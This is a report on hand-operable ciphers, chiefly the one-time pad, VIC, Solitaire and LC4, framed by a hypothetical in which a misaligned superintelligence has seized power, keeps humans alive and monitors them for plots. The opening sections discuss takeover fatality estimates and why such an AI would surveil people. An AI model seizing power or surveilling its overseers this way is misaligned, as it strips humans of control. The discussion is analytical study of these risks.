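# Hand-operable ciphers and the limits of superintelligent surveillance over human coordination

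## The scenario: an AI that keeps humans alive and guards against them

A hand cipher is a method of secret writing that a person can work with pencil, paper and simple objects such as dice or cards. People have used hand ciphers since antiquity, and anyone with a computer can quickly break most of them. The one-time pad is an exception. It combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can't read the message, because the intercepted text doesn't contain the information needed to recover it. Most human advantages over a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds at practically everything, look temporary, but the pad's secrecy against eavesdropping is mathematically proven.

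Hence the question: if a superintelligence cannot break a cipher worked by hand, can the people it rules plot in secret?

The question assumes that a superintelligence has taken decisive power, keeps humans alive, and guards against them as a possible danger. This report calls such a system a custodian AI. Much of the writing on AI risk expects that everyone would be dead instead, so the scenario needs some defence before the report turns to ciphers.

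### Why an AI with all the power might leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Misaligned AIs here are ones that go badly against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. Greenblatt guessed that such a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, in expectation, and that literal human extinction within 300 years would be about 25% likely. Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they are still useful because they lay out the reasoning behind the 25% step by step.

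The scenario assumes that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industry on a scale that boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for material. Sparing people would require little of the AI, mainly a delay while it moves them into shelters or holds off the worst of the environmental damage. Greenblatt put that delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Delay matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of its reach, but the loss comes to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually hold.

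Because keeping humans alive would take so little, a very small motive would be enough. The AI might care about people slightly as a result of its training, or some other power, such as aliens it expects to meet, might reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that the AI would have a small motive of this kind. He put the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%, since the AI might be impatient, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a minor wish. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Further adjustments, mainly for the chance of a much larger motive, bring the risk of extinction through industrial expansion down to about 15%. Another 4% comes from AIs that actively want to kill people or remake them beyond recognition, and about 5% from killing during the takeover itself. Together these make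 up the 25%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post raised the main objection, that it is a fallacy to infer from an AI's "slight caring" that it would spend a slight share of its resources on humans. Suppose the AI must give up one galaxy to preserve the Earth. That galaxy may be only a billionth of the total, but it has a hundred billion stars, and the AI has other uses for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. On this view, an AI with a weak preference for human survival would always choose something it wants more, unless it has some extra feature, such as a taste for variety or steeply diminishing returns on everything else.

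Greenblatt replied that the peaches and apples example describes a slight preference, while the estimate was about caring enough to give up a billionth of what one has, however rich one turns out to be. People often behave this way. Greenblatt suggested that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought this described humans well but not AI agents produced by reinforcement learning.

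The commenter seems to be right about the logic. Keeping humans alive may take few resources, but that doesn't show an AI would do it unless we know that the AI gives each of its goals a share of its resources rather than comparing each use with the alternatives. The argument therefore depends less on the resources required, which are fairly easy to estimate, than on a superintelligence's preferences, which nobody has observed. Later in the same thread, Greenblatt is less optimistic. He puts about 35% on AIs caring enough intrinsically to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, and raises the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. One reader of the Redwood version would go no higher than 10 to 15% for the AI having any reason to keep people around. The custodian scenario is therefore one of several possibilities,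 and estimates of its likelihood vary.

Economics offers a different reason for an AI to keep people alive. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only to acquire things. If it has no rivals and people have nowhere to flee, it has what economists call an encompassing interest in human output, because the less people produce, the less it can take. If it is also patient, it rules as a "rational autocrat", taking some of what people make and leaving them enough to keep making it.

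The scenario's weak point is its assumption that people make something the AI could not get more efficiently without them. Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI would rather rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. Thompson's autocrat is most believable in an early period, when the AI still depends on human workers. This version of custody also gives people the most opportunity to use hand ciphers, because productive workers need schooling and paper, and need to talk to each other.

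Other versions leave much less room. The companion site to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that lists some of the strange forms slight caring could take. The AI might separate people so that they cannot harm each other, edit them into something more to its taste, or digitise their brains and leave them in a simulated environment. The page presents these as illustrations, not forecasts, and describes even a few happy humans in a "terrarium" as an unlikely outcome.

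Ciphers would be no use in several of these arrangements. Isolated people would have nobody to write to. A digitised person's pencil and paper would be states of a computer that the AI presumably owns, so it could read the message as easily as the person could. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that if the AI keeps people for trade, it might do best to store them as copies that never run, because some buyers could prefer them that way. Ciphers matter only if people have bodies, live among each other, and have the use of their hands and some time to themselves, and even someone who accepts the 75% chance of avoiding extinction should give that case a lower probability.

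### What such an AI would have to fear

The usual argument that people without armies or data centres could still threaten a superintelligence is that they have already built one. Soares wrote that a humanity that has just produced a superintelligence could produce another if left unchecked, and that although people alone might stand no chance, the next system they build "could in principle be a problem". Similarly, Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

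The other worry is sabotage. A commenter on Greenblatt's post wrote that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to deal with missile launches, a competing AI, and "various kinds of sabotage". Greenblatt also granted that people would remain at least a slight threat to an AI that had taken over without total dominance. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and some people doubt that a securely established superintelligence would need to watch humans closely at all.

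Soares drew a harsher conclusion from the danger of a rival, writing in a footnote that killing everyone sounds much easier than building monitoring pervasive enough to catch every attempt to create a competing superintelligence while clever people try to subvert that monitoring. A custodian AI by definition keeps people alive, so whatever its reason for doing so, it has to take on the harder task of monitoring them.

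The two threats differ in how much they depend on secret communication. One person with a wrench can damage a pumping station without needing a cipher. Building a rival AI takes chips, electricity, a site and a number of skilled people who trust each other and work together for months or years. Large-scale sabotage, timed so that repairs cannot keep up, also needs many people to act on a shared plan. Ciphers help only plots that involve several people, which are also the plots a custodian AI would have most reason to worry about.

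### A cipher in one line

Julius Caesar used one of the simplest ciphers in his private letters. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that with a shift of three

MEET AT NOON becomes PHHW DW QRRQ.

The readable message, MEET AT NOON, is the plaintext, and the enciphered form, PHHW DW QRRQ, is the ciphertext. The key is the number three, the secret that turns the plaintext into the ciphertext and back. A friend who knows the key can read the message by moving each letter back three places.

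Anyone else can soon read a message in a shift cipher too. The English alphabet allows only 25 shifts that change anything, and a stranger can try them all on paper in a few minutes. One shift gives English and the rest give gibberish, so the stranger learns both the message and the key. The cipher fails because it has few keys and because wrong keys are easy to recognize. Designers of stronger ciphers mostly address the first weakness by using too many keys for anyone to try in a reasonable time, but this does not protect against an opponent with unlimited time and machinery. The one-time pad also removes the second weakness, because trying every key produces every possible message of that length, with nothing to mark the true one.

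### Three adversaries

"The AI is watching" can mean very different things, and a lot of confusion about ciphers and superintelligence comes from switching between these meanings. Suppose two people want to arrange a meeting. They once spent an hour together and agreed on a key, and they now live in different towns.

Adversary A has unlimited computing power and reads every message that anyone transmits, whether by letter, telephone, radio or a hidden note carried by courier. It sees only the messages, so it did not see the two friends choose their key and does not see them write.

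Adversary B can do everything A can, and it also has sensors in many places, including cameras in the streets and microphones in many of the houses, but it does not cover everywhere. The friends may know of a spot it does not cover, or may only believe they do. Against B, secrecy depends on both the cipher and where a person is when the plaintext is exposed.

Adversary C observes every person at all times. It sees the friends write MEET AT NOON before they encrypt it, and it observed them agreeing on the key. C has to infer only what a person thinks but never writes down or says.

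C should be taken seriously because a custodian AI can make more watchers. A human police state would need too many resources for C, since it has to find its watchers among the people it watches. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter estimated that several superintelligent AI police for every human being would use little energy compared with keeping those humans alive, and far less than a trillionth of the available resources. The estimate depends on the AI already having mature robotics and plenty of industry. An AI in the first years after a takeover might have neither, and would then be closer to B.

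The theory of ciphers concerns adversary A. Its founding paper is Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon set aside methods that hide the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, as "primarily a psychological problem". He studied ciphers that the enemy knows are in use, and assumed the enemy has any special equipment needed to intercept and record the signal. Because he also put no limit on the enemy's powers of calculation, his results apply unchanged to a superintelligence.

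But the allowance covers only intercepting and calculating. A proof that a cipher is secure relates a plaintext, a key and a ciphertext, and assumes that the enemy has only the ciphertext. It doesn't cover a camera above the desk or a friend who talks. If adversary B photographs the key through a window, it can read the message even though the proof is still correct.

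## Why unlimited computing power cannot break a one-time pad

Suppose the two friends replace the shift cipher with a one-time pad, and adversary A reads everything they send. On the day they met, they drew a few hundred letters at random from a hat, putting each one back before the next draw. They wrote the letters down in order, and each took home a copy. Now one of them wants to tell the other to meet at dawn.

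### Working the cipher by hand

The friends number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender writes DAWN and copies the next four unused letters of the list, XQKR, underneath. The sender then adds each pair of numbers, subtracts 26 from any sum of 26 or more, and turns the results back into letters.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | D = 3 | A = 0 | W = 22 | N = 13 |
| Key | X = 23 | Q = 16 | K = 10 | R = 17 |
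| Sum | 26 | 16 | 32 | 30 |
| After taking away 26 where needed | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Ciphertext | A | Q | G | E |

One friend sends AQGE. The other looks up the same four key letters on the second copy of the list and subtracts them from the message, adding 26 to any result below zero. For the first letter, 0 − 23 is −23, and adding 26 gives 3, which is D. The rest of DAWN comes out the same way. Both friends then destroy those four key letters and never use them again.

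A one-time pad is a shift cipher in which every letter gets its own random shift, which removes the patterns codebreakers look for. In an example from Smart's textbook *Cryptography*, the key FUIAT turns HELLO into MYTLH, so the two Ls become T and L. An ordinary shift cipher would have left a visible double letter.

Spies have often done the same thing with digits, adding them in columns without carrying. The Soviet intelligence officer Rudolf Abel had a pad of five-digit groups when the FBI caught him in 1957, according to a review by Arbekov and Molotkov (2025).

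### Trying every key

Adversary A has the ciphertext AQGE and knows exactly how the cipher works. It can try all 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 keys, which is trivial for a modern computer. Here are a few of the results.

| Key tried | What AQGE becomes |
|---|---|
| XQKR | DAWN |
| NCSR | NOON |
| XWOU | DUSK |
| TMVP | HELP |
| AAAA | AQGE |

Exactly one key produces any given four-letter text from AQGE, and anyone can find that key by subtracting the text from the ciphertext. So when A has tried every key, it has a list of every possible four-letter text, each appearing once, which it could have written out before it intercepted anything.

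Only one key to the shift cipher gave English, so the stranger knew when to stop, but with a one-time pad a great many keys give English. *Vernam, Mauborgne, and Friedman*, by the computer scientist Bellovin, recounts how the American codebreaker William Friedman worked out around 1920 why this defeats a codebreaker. With an older cipher, a codebreaker who finds a key that fits one part of the message can test it on the next part. If that part also turns into sense, the guess was probably right. In a random key, one part has no connection with the next, so the codebreaker has no way to check a guess.

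Knowing part of the message doesn't help A much either. If A learns that the message starts with D, it can work out that the key starts with X, but this is true for both DAWN and DUSK, and A still knows nothing more about the other three letters. If it later learns the whole message, perhaps because the friends mention their dawn meeting in an ordinary letter, it can recover the key XQKR, but this is useless because the friends will never use that part of the pad again.

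### Perfect secrecy and its proof

The example suggests that AQGE tells A nothing, but "nothing" needs a definition. Shannon (1945), in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, gave one in terms of probabilities. Before intercepting anything, the enemy thinks some messages more likely than others. These probabilities are its prior. After the interception it can work out new probabilities that take the ciphertext into account. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the new probabilities always equal the old ones:

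P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m), for every message m and every ciphertext c.

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the probability that the message is m given that the ciphertext is c, and the right side is the probability that it is m before anyone has seen the ciphertext. Reyzin's lecture notes, *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, explain the same condition in terms of guessing. Any guess the adversary makes about the message is as likely to be right without the ciphertext as with it.

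For a message of n letters, there are 26ⁿ possible keys of the same length, all equally likely. The sender uses the next key on the pad, whatever the message is.

Suppose the message is m. The ciphertext will be c only if the key is the one list of letters that you get by subtracting m from c. The chance of that key is 1/26ⁿ, so

P(C = c | M = m) = 1/26ⁿ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on m. Every message is equally likely to produce this ciphertext, so the overall probability of seeing it, P(C = c), is also 1/26ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

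P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) × P(C = c | M = m) / P(C = c) = P(M = m) × (1/26ⁿ) / (1/26ⁿ) = P(M = m).

The two fractions cancel and the prior is all that remains.

This argument holds however fast the adversary, A, can calculate. With unlimited computing power, A could apply Bayes' rule exactly to every possible message, but it would end up with the same probabilities it had before seeing the ciphertext.

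The proof requires every possible key to be equally likely, the choice of key to be independent of the message, and A to know nothing about the key beyond what the ciphertext reveals. Each key letter can be used only once, because a second message under the same letters would give A the consistency check it lacked. The proof covers only secrecy, so A may still be able to alter a message on the way.

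### Why quantum computers and P = NP make no difference

Most ciphers in use today offer computational security, which means that breaking them takes too many steps for any real machine. Smart notes that nobody can prove such a system secure, because nobody can be sure that the best known attack is the best possible one. He advises expecting any such system to break eventually, through faster computers or a better algorithm. A superintelligence might find such an algorithm within hours.

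The most extreme version of this worry is a proof that P = NP. Roughly, NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and P is the class where it can quickly find one. Nobody knows whether the two are the same. The short key of an ordinary cipher is easy to check, because with a page of ciphertext the right key gives readable text and a wrong one almost certainly doesn't. If P equalled NP, and the method for finding answers were fast in practice as well as in theory, A could find the key without trying every possible one.

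That method would not help A read a message encrypted with the pad. A could ask it for a key that turns AQGE into an English word, and it might return NCSR, which gives NOON, but it could just as well return XWOU, which gives DUSK. An ordinary laptop can try all 456,976 possible keys almost instantly, so for this message A can already do what a proof of P = NP might let it do for longer ones, and A still can't tell when the friends will meet.

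Quantum computers fail against the one-time pad for the same reason. They can factor large numbers much faster than any known ordinary method, which threatens widely used systems such as RSA that rely on factoring being hard. They can also speed up a search for a key that passes some test. But the pad involves no factoring, and no test of the ciphertext alone can identify the true key. The pad is information-theoretically secure, which means the ciphertext lacks the information needed to break it, however it is processed.

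### Why the key has to be as long as the message

The pad is a nuisance to use because the friends need a letter of key for every letter they will ever send, and they had to make all of it in advance. Shannon proved that no cipher can give the same protection with a short key that they could memorise.

Reyzin gives the simplest version of the argument, which only involves counting. Suppose A intercepts a ciphertext that no key could have produced from some particular message. Then A can rule out that message, so it has learned something and the secrecy is not perfect. To prevent this, every possible message needs at least one key that turns it into that ciphertext. The same key can't turn two messages into the same ciphertext, because the receiver couldn't tell which one was sent. So there must be at least as many keys as messages.

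Smart works through a small cipher that breaks this rule. It has four possible messages (a, b, c and d) but only three keys. One ciphertext can't come from a or b under any key, so an eavesdropper who sees it can rule both out, and the probability of d rises from 30% to about 86%. Learning this takes no difficult calculation. With three keys and four messages, every ciphertext must exclude at least one message.

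Shannon's more general result uses a measure of uncertainty now called entropy and written H. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a letter drawn at random from 26 has about 4.7, and something already certain has none. For perfect secrecy, the key must carry at least as much uncertainty as the message:

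H(K) ≥ H(M).

To see why, think about what A doesn't know once it has the ciphertext. If someone handed it the key, it could read the message at once. Its uncertainty about the message therefore can't be greater than its uncertainty about the key. Its uncertainty about the key can't, on average, have gone up because it saw the ciphertext. And if the cipher has perfect secrecy, its uncertainty about the message is still what it was at the start. Written out, with H(M | C) for the average uncertainty about the message that remains after seeing the ciphertext, this is

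H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ H(K).

The argument doesn't depend on how the cipher works, so a more ingenious design can't avoid the bound. It still holds if the friends scramble the letters ten times or mix in random nonsense that the receiver knows how to discard. Reyzin's definition of a cipher is broad enough to let the sender make extra random choices of this kind. If the friends also keep their method secret, the choice of method becomes part of the key, and it helps only to the extent that A is unsure which method they chose.

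Stretching a short key also makes the cipher breakable. If the friends memorise twenty random digits and use a formula to turn them into a million, the result can look perfectly random to a person, but it holds only twenty digits' worth of uncertainty. Adversary A can try all 10²⁰ starting values, and once it has enough ciphertext (an amount related to the unicity distance), normally only one of them will give sensible text.

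The friends can use less key by saying less. Shannon noted that if the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", a key with two settings is enough. Under one setting 0 means yes and 1 means no, and under the other they swap, so choosing the setting by a single secret coin toss hides the answer perfectly. If the friends agree in advance on a list of 26 messages and give each one a letter, a single key letter will hide any of them, however long its full text is. Shannon also showed that removing the redundancy from ordinary language before enciphering it reduces the key needed in the same proportion, and that no further reduction is possible.

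Ciphers that meet the bound exactly differ little in structure. Smart sets out Shannon's theorem that a cipher with equal numbers of messages, keys and ciphertexts has perfect secrecy only if all its keys are equally likely and exactly one key turns any given message into any given ciphertext. The pad has this structure, and so would any other perfectly secret cipher that used no more key than necessary. Adding letters is a convenient way to get this structure by hand.

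### From a banker's codebook to a proof

Before anyone had a proof that a cipher was unbreakable, even a good mathematician's confidence in one was unreliable. Carl Friedrich Gauss thought a cipher would be unbreakable if the number of substitutes for each letter were proportional to how often it occurs, and the writer picked among them at random. Arbekov and Molotkov note that this cipher is still weak.

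Bellovin, in *Frank Miller*, traced the earliest known one-time pad to a telegraph codebook that Miller, a Sacramento banker, published in 1882. Telegraph codes replaced words and phrases with numbers, and Miller told his readers to disguise each number by adding a "shift-number" to it. The shift-numbers had to be irregular, and the sender had to strike each one off the list after using it. Bellovin doubted that anyone had used the system for real messages, but documents described in *Further Information on Miller's 1882 One-Time Pad* (2016) suggest that someone did.

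The idea came up again during the First World War. Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, designed a teleprinter attachment that combined each character of a message with a character from a paper tape of key. Joseph Mauborgne, an officer in the US Army Signal Corps, worked with the company on it. In the usual account, from the historian David Kahn, Vernam supplied the random key and Mauborgne saw that it must never repeat. Bellovin concluded from the surviving letters and memos that Vernam almost certainly thought of the non-repeating key instead, and that Mauborgne more likely than not suggested making it random, though Bellovin considers the second point debatable.

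Neither of them seems to have understood how much depended on this. A tape with a million characters of key would have needed a reel more than two metres across, so Vernam's colleague Lyman Morehouse proposed combining two short loops of tape instead. The loops, 1,000 and 999 characters long, return to the same alignment only after 999,000 characters. In August 1918 US military intelligence called the result "absolutely indecipherable".

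The two loops produce 999,000 characters of key from only 1,999 random ones, so by Shannon's bound, which was not yet known, they can't give perfect secrecy to more than 1,999 characters of traffic. Friedman, who was working at a private laboratory called Riverbank, attacked the system using roughly as many messages as a busy wartime station might send in a day. In late November 1919 Mauborgne apparently wrote to the laboratory's owner that "there never was, as there never will be, a real solution". Ten days later the owner telegraphed that Friedman had one. Soon afterwards Friedman wrote down the conditions that an unbreakable running key has to meet, and Bellovin credits him with the first clear statement that the genuine one-time system is secure and why.

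Proofs followed in the 1940s. The Soviet engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov gave one in a short classified report dated 19 June 1941. Arbekov and Molotkov write that it remains little known, although it was declassified more than thirty years ago. Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reached the result independently in a confidential report of September 1945 and published it in 1949.

In between, in 1948, Shannon published the paper that founded information theory, the mathematics behind modern communications. Diffie (2015) argues in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that this theory came out of Shannon's work on ciphers, although the order of publication suggests the reverse. In his account, the 1945 report introduced the ideas of information theory in order to study secrecy, and both papers grew out of that report.

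### What an eavesdropper still knows

Perfect secrecy means that intercepting the ciphertext adds nothing to what the adversary knows. It puts no limit on what the adversary knew already.

Suppose A has read years of ordinary letters between the two friends and noticed that they nearly always meet early. Before it intercepts the message, it gives a 95% probability to DAWN, 3% to NOON and 2% to DUSK. It then intercepts AQGE. Each of the three messages had the same chance, 1 in 456,976, of producing those letters, so A has no reason to change its estimates and is still 95% sure of DAWN. It can send someone to wait at the meeting place at dawn, and if its estimate was sound, it will be right 19 times out of 20.

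The cipher still works here, but it had very little left to protect. By the entropy formula, A started with only about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the message, compared with about 1.6 bits if the three times had been equally likely. If watching the meeting place takes few resources, A can also watch at dawn, noon and dusk without knowing which time was chosen.

A superintelligence can learn nothing about the message from AQGE, however much computing power it has, but it may be able to infer a great deal from old letters, known habits and other evidence of what two people are likely to say. The theorem holds for any prior, including a very sharp one. People who know they are predictable could make some of their choices at random. If the friends list six possible times and the sender rolls a die to choose one, A's best guess about the time has only a one-in-six chance of being right,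 however well it understands them, as long as it can't learn how the die fell.

The length of a message also stays visible, because the pad turns a text of n letters into a ciphertext of n letters. The proof compares only messages of the same length. If A thinks the meeting will be at either NOON or MIDNIGHT, A can conclude from an eight-letter ciphertext that it will be at midnight. The friends can avoid this by filling out every message to a fixed length, say twenty letters, but then every message uses up twenty letters of key.

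If the friends write in cipher only when they are planning to meet, A learns that a meeting is coming as soon as a message goes out, even without reading it. Shannon answered this objection in a footnote by counting "no message" as one of the possible messages. When the friends have nothing to say, they send an enciphered blank. If they send four letters every evening, A can no longer tell when they have something to say. Each of them would use 1,460 letters of key a year, which is a tolerable amount of work with a hat and a pencil.

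A custodian AI would still see two people exchanging ciphertext every evening, and it could punish them for that without reading the messages.

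## Hand ciphers with short keys and what AI mathematics does to them

The two friends have to keep their pad somewhere, and anyone who searches the house may find it. A key phrase they have both memorized can't be found in a search, so people have kept designing hand ciphers that work from a short key.

People disagree about whether this is a good trade. In the comments on *LC4* (2018), a blog post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier about one such cipher, a reader wrote that the one-time pad was far simpler and that they had taught it to children in the third or fourth grade. Another replied that the pad is very easy to get wrong and then gives essentially no security, while other ciphers still give some to people who repeat a key or choose a weak one. This is a fair point about human codebreakers. Against adversary A, which can try every key, the amount of text the key has to cover matters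 more.

### How much text a short key can hide

A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because the letters before it make it largely predictable. The 3.2-bit difference is redundancy, which lets a codebreaker tell the right key from a wrong one.

Suppose A intercepts a message of n letters. There are 2^(4.7n) strings of that length, and about 2^(1.5n) of them read as English. Decrypting with a wrong key gives what amounts to a random string, so the chance that it reads as English is 2^(−3.2n). If the key has an entropy of H(K) bits, there are 2^H(K) keys to try, and the number of wrong ones that A should expect to give English is

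2^H(K) × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(H(K) − 3.2n).

This number falls to one when n = H(K) / 3.2. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another throughout the message, has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 88.4 bits, so its unicity distance is about 28 letters. For a 128-bit key, a common size in computer ciphers, it is 40 letters.

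With a 128-bit key and a ten-letter message, about 2⁹⁶ wrong keys decrypt the ciphertext to readable English, so A can rule out hardly anything. With sixty letters, the expected number of such keys is 2^(−64), so if A finds a readable text, it has found the message.

All the text sent under the same key counts towards the total. If the friends send four letters of text every evening under one key, they reach 40 letters on the tenth evening. If they used the same 128 bits as a pad, they would have 27 random letters, which would give perfect secrecy but run out in less than a week.

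Once a message is longer than the cipher's unicity distance, only the work of finding the key protects it. That work can be enormous, and designers of hand ciphers have tried several ways to make it so.

### The VIC cipher

In 1953 American investigators obtained a hollow nickel containing a message in digits. They could not read it until 1957, when the Soviet spy Reino Häyhänen, codenamed VICTOR, defected and explained the method.

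A VIC agent memorised a phrase, a date and a personal number of one or two digits. For each message, the agent picked five random digits, called the keygroup, and worked through these steps.

1. Subtract five digits of the date from the keygroup, without borrowing. Stretch the result by chain addition, which means adding neighbouring digits, dropping any tens and writing the sum at the end of the line. Starting from 31415, for example, chain addition produces 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. Combine the result with the first twenty letters of the phrase to get a line of ten digits, and use chain addition again to make fifty more.
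2. Turn the message into digits with a table that gives eight common letters one digit each and all other letters two. In one such table A is 5, N is 3, D is 66 and W is 83, so DAWN becomes 665833. No letter has 6 or 8 as its single digit, so the receiver knows that a 6 or an 8 begins a pair.
3. Write the digits in rows under a line of key digits and copy them out column by column, in the order the key gives. Then do the same again with a second key and a grid that has triangular areas, which the agent fills last.
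4. Insert the keygroup into the result, at a place that depends on the last digit of the date.

Rijmenants's *Russian VIC cipher* (2005) calls VIC the strongest cipher known to have been used in the field and says the FBI could read the message only because of Häyhänen's information. But the Americans were trying to break it without knowing the method. Jozef Kollár later showed how to attack the cipher when the method is known. *Cold War Russian Cipher May Finally be Solved* (2016), a Taylor & Francis press release on Kollár's article, says that someone who understands the algorithm can crack the cipher, but that this is close to impossible for someone who doesn't.

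The weak point is the first step, where the agent reduces a twenty-letter phrase to a single line of ten digits. Nearly everything afterwards depends on that line, which has ten billion possible values. Adding the other secret digits that matter brings the total to about 38 bits, which a modern computer can search in less than a day. A custodian AI would have every published description of the method, so it would not need a defector to explain it.

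### Solitaire

*The Solitaire Encryption Algorithm* (Schneier, 1999) describes a cipher worked with a deck of cards and meant to stay secure even if the enemy knows the method. Schneier designed it for Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*, whose characters use it, and intended it for agents who could be prosecuted for owning cipher equipment.

The deck has 52 cards and two different jokers, A and B. The two correspondents put their decks in the same secret order, which is the key. The cards count from 1 to 52, and either joker counts as 53. The sender adds a string of letters, called the keystream, to the message, and produces each letter of it as follows.

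1. Move joker A down one place.
2. Move joker B down two places.
3. Swap all the cards above the upper joker with all the cards below the lower one. This is the triple cut.
4. Read the number of the bottom card, and move that many cards from the top of the deck to just above the bottom card. This is the count cut.
5. Read the number of the top card, count down that many cards, and write down the card after them. If it is a joker, start again from step 1.

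Here is the first round with a deck in its natural order. A joker that moves past the bottom of the deck continues from just below the top card.

| After | Order of the deck |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 52, A, B |
| Moving joker A | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 52, B, A |
| Moving joker B | 1, B, 2, 3, 4 … 52, A |
| Triple cut | B, 2, 3, 4 … 52, A, 1 |
| Count cut | 2, 3, 4 … 52, A, B, 1 |

The top card is now 2 and the card after the first two is 4, so the sender adds 4 to the first letter of the message. Solitaire numbers the alphabet from A = 1, so the D in DAWN goes from 4 to 8, which is H. The next letter needs another full round, and one mistake with the cards spoils every letter after it. Schneier warned that a reasonably long message can take an evening.

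A deck of 54 cards has about 2.3 × 10⁷¹ possible orders, or 237 bits. Few people can memorise a random deck, so Schneier also gave a way to set the order from a passphrase. He put the randomness of English phrases at only about 1.4 bits a character and therefore recommended at least 80 characters.

Crowley soon found a flaw, which he reported in *Problems with Bruce Schneier's "Solitaire"* (1999). In a random keystream, neighbouring letters should match about once in 26 times, or 3.85%. Crowley ran Solitaire on a computer for 26 million pairs and counted 1,156,105 matches, or 4.45%, where chance would give about a million.

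Shiu (2019), in *Analysis of Solitaire*, worked out most of the cause. One round of cuts leaves long stretches of the deck in their old order, and sometimes the count cut puts the same stretch back on top. The sender then reads the same top card, counts down to the same place and writes the same letter. Shiu calculated that this should produce a match rate of 4.38%, close to the observed rate. Mixing the deck well enough to prevent this might take 25 rounds per letter, which nobody would do by hand.

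The bias leaks about 0.0005 bits per letter, which Shiu thought did not seem too harmful for messages of up to a few hundred letters, but the leak adds up over longer texts. In one of Shiu's examples, a suspected dissident is accused of using Solitaire to leak a 10,000-character document and claims the message was an innocent document of the same length. An expert can work out the keystream each document would require and count the repeats. The true document's keystream should have about 444 repeats, and the false one's about 385. This test would fail with a one-time pad, because both keystreams would look equally random.

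In *More Cryptanalysis of Solitaire* (2019), Schneier admitted to a "dumb mistake" that sometimes lets two different deck orders lead to the same next one. He still judged the cipher secure for the short messages people would send by hand, and expected it to remain so. His judgment concerns what codebreakers can do in practice. Adversary A does not need the bias, since it can try every order of the deck.

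### LC4

Alan Kaminsky's LC4, also written ElsieFour, arranges 36 tiles in a square. *The low tech cipher LC4* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) gives the algorithm and a sample key that fills the square.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | w | q | n | a | z |
| 2 | b | 3 | x | _ | i | e |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 | g | 5 | o |
| 4 | y | s | l | t | c | v |
| 5 | f | p | r | d | 8 | 2 |
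| 6 | u | # | 6 | j | m | k |

Each tile has a number from 0 to 35 that stands for a move. Dividing the number by 6 gives the steps down, and the remainder gives the steps right. Tile h is number 17, so its move is two down and five right. A marker starts on the top left tile, which here is h.

To encipher the letter d, the sender finds d in row 5, column 4, and from there makes the move given by the marked tile, two down and five right. Wrapping round at the edges, this leads to row 1, column 3, where the tile q gives the ciphertext letter. The sender then slides the row that held d one place to the right and the column that held q one place down, each time putting the tile pushed off the end back in at the start. Finally, the sender moves the marker by the value of q, which is 26, or four down and two right. It lands on l, which is the marked tile for the next letter.

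Every letter of the message changes the square that enciphers the rest. To keep two messages from starting alike, the sender first runs six random characters through the cipher. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to arrange the tiles. The sender only has to add numbers and slide tiles, but it is still easy to make mistakes. Programming Praxis' *Elsie Four* (2018) reports three attempts to encipher the sample message by hand, the best of which got fourteen characters right.

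As of May 2018, nobody had solved a public challenge using the full version of LC4. In a comment under the ScienceBlogs post, the codebreaker George Lasry compared LC4 with Chaocipher, an older design whose key also changes with the message. He thought that two methods that work against Chaocipher would fail against LC4. This is only mild evidence that LC4 is strong, because an unsolved puzzle on a hobbyists' website shows little about what a determined expert could do.

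Schneier pointed out that the tiles themselves can be incriminating, unlike playing cards, though one reader worked out how to replace them with two sets of dominoes.

### Handycipher, Spirale and keys taken from books

Kallick's *Handycipher* (2014) proposed a pen-and-paper cipher that replaces letters with randomly chosen groups of symbols and mixes in meaningless symbols. In *A New Pencil-and-Paper Encryption Algorithm* (2014), Schneier bet "a gazillion dollars" that it was not secure, though he had not analysed it. By 2017, Lasry had solved all the public Handycipher challenges, according to ScienceBlogs' *The Handycipher is an encryption algorithm that doesn’t require a computer program* (2017).

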